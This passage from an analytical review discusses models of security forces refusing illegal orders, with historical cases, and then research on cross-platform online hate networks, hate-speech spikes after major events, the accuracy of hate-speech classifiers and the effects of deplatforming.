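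An earlier model suggests how large the effect could be. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who wants a policy that breaks human rights law and many agents who decide how hard to work at carrying it out. If they do little, the ruler is more likely to lose power, and they may then be punished. In the article's numerical example, agents put 2 units of effort into a legal order. Given an illegal one, they may settle at either 1.88 units or 0.59. By the article's formula, each agent's chance of punishment is about 3% at the higher level and 84% at the lower one, so it makes sense for each agent to choose the level they expect from the others.

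The ruler may then prefer to obey the law to keep his agents working. To stay legal, he will give up at most 0.12 units of the policy he wants if he expects the higher level of effort, and as much as 1.41 if he expects the lower level. Expectations therefore largely determine how much he will give up in this example, although agents would have no reason to hold back if there were no chance of punishment. Dragu and Polborn also point out that this can mislead anyone comparing countries, because a country with weak penalties may respect the law more than one with strong penalties if its agents expect each other to hold back.

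Doubts about the loyalty of security forces could also make a ruler more violent. In the formal model in *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé 2019), leaders have an incentive to repress because it can make their hold on power look more secure than it is, which deters soldiers and other agents from deserting.

### Refusal and obedience in practice

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Egyptian soldiers did not use force against the crowds and Hosni Mubarak fell, while Syrian soldiers did and Bashar al-Assad held on to power until 2024. Dragu and Polborn cite both countries as evidence that a ruler's options depend on his soldiers. But the contrast doesn't show that expectations made the difference. *The Dictator's Endgame* (2018) explains such choices by the interests of military leaders, who defend a dictator if their safety and wealth depend on him and desert if they would do better by joining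 the opposition or staging a coup. Egypt's generals had an attractive alternative, since they took power when Mubarak left.

Interests and expectations are hard to separate, because an officer's interest in staying loyal depends on whether the regime will survive, and that depends partly on other officers. Romania in 1989 is more informative because the same army first obeyed and then changed sides. Troops fired on protesters in Timișoara on 17 December, and five days later the army went over to the opposition. Officers' careers and privileges can hardly have changed much in that time, but their expectations of what others would do could have. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, concludes from the Romanian case that expectations about others' participation influenced members of the regime as well as protesters. But other things changed that week too, including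 the spread of the protests to Bucharest and the death of the defence minister.

A protest can end peacefully without soldiers refusing orders. On 9 October 1989, tens of thousands of people prepared to march in Leipzig. According to Mark Thompson, East Germany had police, workers' militia and the Stasi in the city, and its leader Erich Honecker praised the crackdown at Tiananmen Square that same day. The march went ahead without a massacre. One explanation, based on the logic of expectations, is that leaders doubted their forces would obey. But Slantchev and Matush argue that governments in Eastern Europe still had reliable forces and chose not to use them. To decide between these accounts, historians would need evidence of what commanders and leaders believed at the time.

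### What this means for advocates, and for automation

If expectations matter this much, human rights advocates have a reason to address soldiers and police as well as governments. Dragu and Polborn suggest that publicising human rights law can help even when courts are weak, provided the law's main points are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. A public campaign should therefore work better than briefing each commander in private, because commanders also need to know what the others have heard. A ruler can respond by reorganising his forces, for example by relying on an elite unit whose obedience nobody doubts.

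Technology could weaken this restraint by making the order to shoot unnecessary. Soldiers who refuse orders can bring down a regime only once dissent has become strong, and the 2021 model predicts that fewer movements will get that far. Prevention also needs agents, but the drop in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found in China suggests that it may come to depend on fewer of them. Their study doesn't examine whether the remaining staff are more obedient. But an analyst who adds a name to a watch list is further from any violence than a soldier who fires into a crowd, and may have less reason to fear a trial if the regime falls.

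## Research on online hate across platforms

Social media companies also try to stop people from organising when they remove hateful groups. Lupu has worked with the physicist Neil Johnson and his research group at George Washington University to study how well removal works. They mainly ask whether one platform can control hateful content when its users can link to other platforms. Their research does not test the 2021 repression model, because it measures hate speech rather than dissent and concerns companies that enforce their own rules rather than governments that censor and watch their opponents.

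Richard Sear, a data analyst in the group, said in GW Today's *GW Study* (2023) that people banned from a platform "don't just stop using the internet". He said they regroup elsewhere but still want access to mainstream platforms because they can find recruits there.

### Links between six platforms

Lupu co-authored the group's map of these connections, *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content* (Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues, 2021), published in *Scientific Reports*. In the paper, a "cluster" is a group, page or channel that users can join. The researchers counted a cluster as a hate cluster if 2 of its 20 most recent posts contained hate when they checked it.

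A cluster counts as a hate cluster if at least two of its latest 20 posts are hateful, so most of its posts can be harmless, and chance affects which clusters qualify. If one post in ten is hateful and the hateful posts are scattered at random, a cluster has about a 61% chance of qualifying. If one in twenty is hateful, the chance is about 26%.

The researchers found 1,245 hate clusters, which published 29.77 million posts between June 2019 and March 2020. Facebook, Instagram and the Russian network VKontakte (VK) actively moderated posts, while Gab, Telegram and 4Chan moderated much less. Links connected 341 of the clusters, directly or through other clusters, into one network. The other 904 were outside it, so the study does not show that all online hate forms a single network.

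Facebook automatically blocked posts that linked to 4Chan, but a Facebook user could link to a VKontakte group that linked to 4Chan, which put 4Chan two clicks away. Facebook's moderators might also think they had broken up a set of hateful pages when the pages were still connected through other platforms, and the same material could later return. Only VKontakte and Telegram had links to all the other platforms, and links from VKontakte to Telegram made up 41% of all cross-platform links.

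The map shows which links exist, but not how many people follow them. The researchers did track hateful and false content about COVID-19 as it appeared on different platforms, but some of it may have appeared on each platform independently, since everyone was reacting to the same news.

### A proposal to make the routes longer

In George Washington University's *Malicious Content Exploits Pathways Between Platforms To Thrive Online, Subvert Moderation* (2021), Lupu compared the platforms' difficulties to those of individual countries trying to stop COVID-19. Johnson thought the chances of getting every platform to cooperate were "very slim". The researchers therefore looked for measures that pairs of platforms could take without the others and without exchanging sensitive data. They proposed that moderators focus on the shortcuts between platforms, so that people spreading hateful content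 face a higher risk of detection there and have to take longer routes.

In an example with invented numbers, someone wants to pass a video between two groups on the same platform. One route takes two links, through a group on a second platform, and the other takes six links but stays on the first platform. If moderators catch 10% of videos at each link, 81% get through on the short route and only 53% on the long one. The long route also takes more time, which matters for content meant to exploit a breaking event. People will use the shortcut until the risk of detection on the second platform outweighs the trouble of four extra links.

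Velásquez and colleagues worked this out mathematically but did not test it on a platform. They write that what will happen in practice "remains an empirical question". An earlier paper from Johnson's group, *Social media cluster dynamics create resilient global hate highways* (2018), gives a reason for caution. In its model, making a platform gradually harder to use can cause hate networks to re-route around it suddenly and perhaps strengthen their links elsewhere. The proposal would also be hard to apply to routes through Telegram, which would have little reason to help.

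The researchers also suggested capping the size of clusters or diluting them with other content, but they expected both to be much harder.

### Hate speech after major events

Lupu led the group's next large study, *Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023), published in *PLOS ONE*. It covers 59 million English-language posts from 1,150 hate communities on the same six platforms between June 2019 and December 2020. The researchers chose the communities by a similar 2-in-20 rule. Four people coded 31,323 posts by hand for seven types of hate. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type on 26,354 of these posts and tested the classifiers on the other 4,969.

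They then looked at what happened around the four events in 2020 that went with the largest spikes.

| Event | Main increases in hate speech |
|---|---|
| US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, January | Religion 90%, antisemitism 65% |
| Refugee crisis at the Turkish–Greek border, February–March | Immigration, with little change in other types |
| Murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, May | Race 250%, gender identity or sexual orientation 75%, ethnicity or nationalism 60%, gender 50%, antisemitism 40% |
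| US elections, November | Gender identity or sexual orientation over 100%, immigration 50% |

Hate spread surprisingly far beyond the subject of the event. Around the election, this was partly because people used anti-LGBTQ slurs as general insults against politicians and voters. Events that seem similar can have very different effects. The police killing of Breonna Taylor in March 2020 drew little reaction in these communities, perhaps because the national media paid it little attention at first.

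After George Floyd's murder, racial hate rose by the largest percentage on Facebook, where it increased tenfold within days and was still five times its earlier level a month later. 4Chan, which supplied most of the data, had the largest rise in the number of posts. In George Washington University's *GW Study Links Offline Events to Spikes in Online Hate Speech* (2023), Lupu advised moderators on mainstream platforms to watch what people say on fringe ones. That seems sensible, but the study doesn't test whether hate rises on fringe platforms first.

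Over the whole period, total posts in the communities rose from about 60,000 to 100,000 a day, while hateful posts rose from about 20,000 to 25,000, so the hateful share fell from roughly a third to a quarter.

### How far to trust the figures

The study can't show that the events caused the increases. The researchers read 500 hateful posts from around each spike and concluded that the spikes were related to the events, which makes coincidence unlikely. But they could not separate the effect of an event from that of media coverage or politicians' comments about it. The sample is also unrepresentative because it contains only public communities that the team found and judged hateful. A tenfold rise in those communities on Facebook is weak evidence of what an ordinary Facebook user saw.

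The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 98.3%, depending on the type of hate. These figures may make the classifiers look better than they were. By the study's count, racism was the most common type and appeared in nearly 7 million of the 59 million posts, so a program that never flagged racism would be right about 88% of the time.

Accuracy is even less informative for rarer types of hate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts contain one type of hate, and a classifier finds 120 of them but wrongly flags 100 other posts. Its accuracy is 98.2%, but its recall, the share of such posts it finds, is only 60%, and its precision, the share of flagged posts that are correctly flagged, is 55%. The article's main text reports neither measure and leaves performance details to a supplement, though it says human checks found the results highly reliable.

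A classifier that wrongly flags about the same number of posts every day would make the percentage increases look too small. It would be more worrying if its errors increased during a crisis, when people post more angry comments that aren't hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that offensive posts which didn't target a protected group were the main source of false alarms on Twitter. Only 0.29% of the tweets in their sample were hateful, and no classifier they tested, including the language model GPT-5.1, had both high precision and high recall. Classification should be easier in hate communities, where hateful posts are much more common.

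### Can one platform reduce hate on its own?

Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that platforms could do much more on their own. They checked tweets from September 2022 five months later and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still on Twitter, available without anyone having to use another platform.

Although the classifiers made many mistakes, they ranked posts well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Human reviewers could start with the highest-scoring posts. In a simulation, preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate this way cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation did not account for any hate that would move to other platforms.

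Removing whole organisations can also work. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They followed 26,359 people in the organisations' audiences and compared those affected by a removal with those whose organisation Facebook had not yet removed. After a removal, people saw on average nearly 0.5 fewer hateful items per day, from a starting level of 4.9. The loss of the removed members' own posts did not fully explain the fall.

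The people who had seen most of an organisation's content did view and post more hate at first, but within two months of the removal they too were below their earlier level. Thomas and Wahedi worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and outsiders can't check the individual data. The study also can't show what the same people did on other platforms.

In 2023, Lupu and colleagues asked how many banned users move to other platforms and whether they become more extreme. Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline for over six weeks in early 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether its users moved to other fringe sites, using data from people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. Compared with similar users of other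 fringe sites, Parler's users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe site on a given day on a computer, and 15.9 points more likely on a phone. Their total use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

These findings are compatible if only committed users move to other platforms. Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site, while many people in the Facebook study had only loose ties to the organisation. The studies also measure different things, since visiting a fringe site is not the same as seeing or posting hate. A company that wants less hate on its own platform has good reason to remove such organisations, but a government that wants less hate overall also needs to know where people go after a removal.

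The effect of a ban also depends on where users go. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, examined Voat, an alternative to the discussion site Reddit. In the 90 days after Reddit banned a forum for mocking fat people in 2015, activity in the corresponding Voat community rose from 180 interactions to 46,750. Ahmed can't tell whether the same people were active on both sites, but cites earlier research that matched users across the two and found that some had moved. In that research, the community from a QAnon conspiracy theory forum that Reddit banned in 2018 re-formed more successfully. One possible reason, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), is that Voat was tiny in 2015 but already had several QAnon communities by 2018.

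### Later work by Johnson's group

Johnson's group has since extended the map without Lupu as a co-author. In *Adaptive link dynamics drive online hate networks and their mainstream influence*, Zheng, Sear and colleagues (2023) found 1,848 hate communities across 13 platforms. These communities had created 340,246 links to one another in two and a half years. Many small platforms held this network together, so the researchers think rules aimed mainly at the largest platforms will miss much of the problem.

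Events also seem to make the network more connected. Verma, Sear and Johnson (2024), in *U.S. Election Hardens Hate Universe*, used the classifier from Lupu's 2023 study to examine the 2020 election. They counted 592 connections involving Telegram on 1–3 November and 2,366 on 4–7 November, about three times as many per day. *City riots fed by transnational and trans-topic web-of-influence* (2025) extends the data to about 30 platforms and finds many connections between the wider network and the channels of Patriotic Alternative, a British far-right group.

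The group's policy calculations are less convincing than its maps. Sear and Johnson (2023), in *Unprecedented reach and rich online journeys drive hate and extremism globally*, argue for containing hate instead of trying to eliminate it, and calculate that 10,000 moderators could contain hate communities with 50 million members. They treat moderators and hate communities as opponents wearing each other down. If the two sides are equally effective and moderators can ambush hateful activity, M moderators can contain M²/2 people. But under another set of equations in the paper, 10,000 equally effective moderators could not defeat even 10,001 opponents.

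The result also depends on the units. If both sides are counted in thousands and the two effectiveness numbers are again set equal, the same 10,000 moderators can contain only 50,000 people. Sear and Johnson call the calculation crude, and it does not show how many moderators platforms need.

Xu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *How hate spreads online and why it returns*, claim that banning ever more hate communities could first stop hateful content from spreading widely and then make it spread again. They thank Lupu for help with data, but he is not an author. In their model, communities form clusters by linking to each other, mostly to their own kind, and moderators sometimes break up a cluster. If most communities are hateful, they form large clusters through which new content can spread. If the numbers of hateful and ordinary communities are similar, neither kind forms clusters large enough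 for hateful content to spread widely. If few are hateful, the ordinary communities form large clusters, and a hateful community that links to one can reach all of it.

This result is theoretical, and Xu and colleagues say that researchers would have to measure the thresholds for any real case. It is also hard to apply to bans, because the simulations keep the total number of communities at 10,000, so each hate community that disappears is in effect replaced by an ordinary one that can pass on hateful content. A real ban adds no such communities and might even reduce their number, because the model includes only ordinary communities connected to hateful ones. The model also simulates whether a single piece of content spreads, but fewer hate communities would probably produce fewer pieces.
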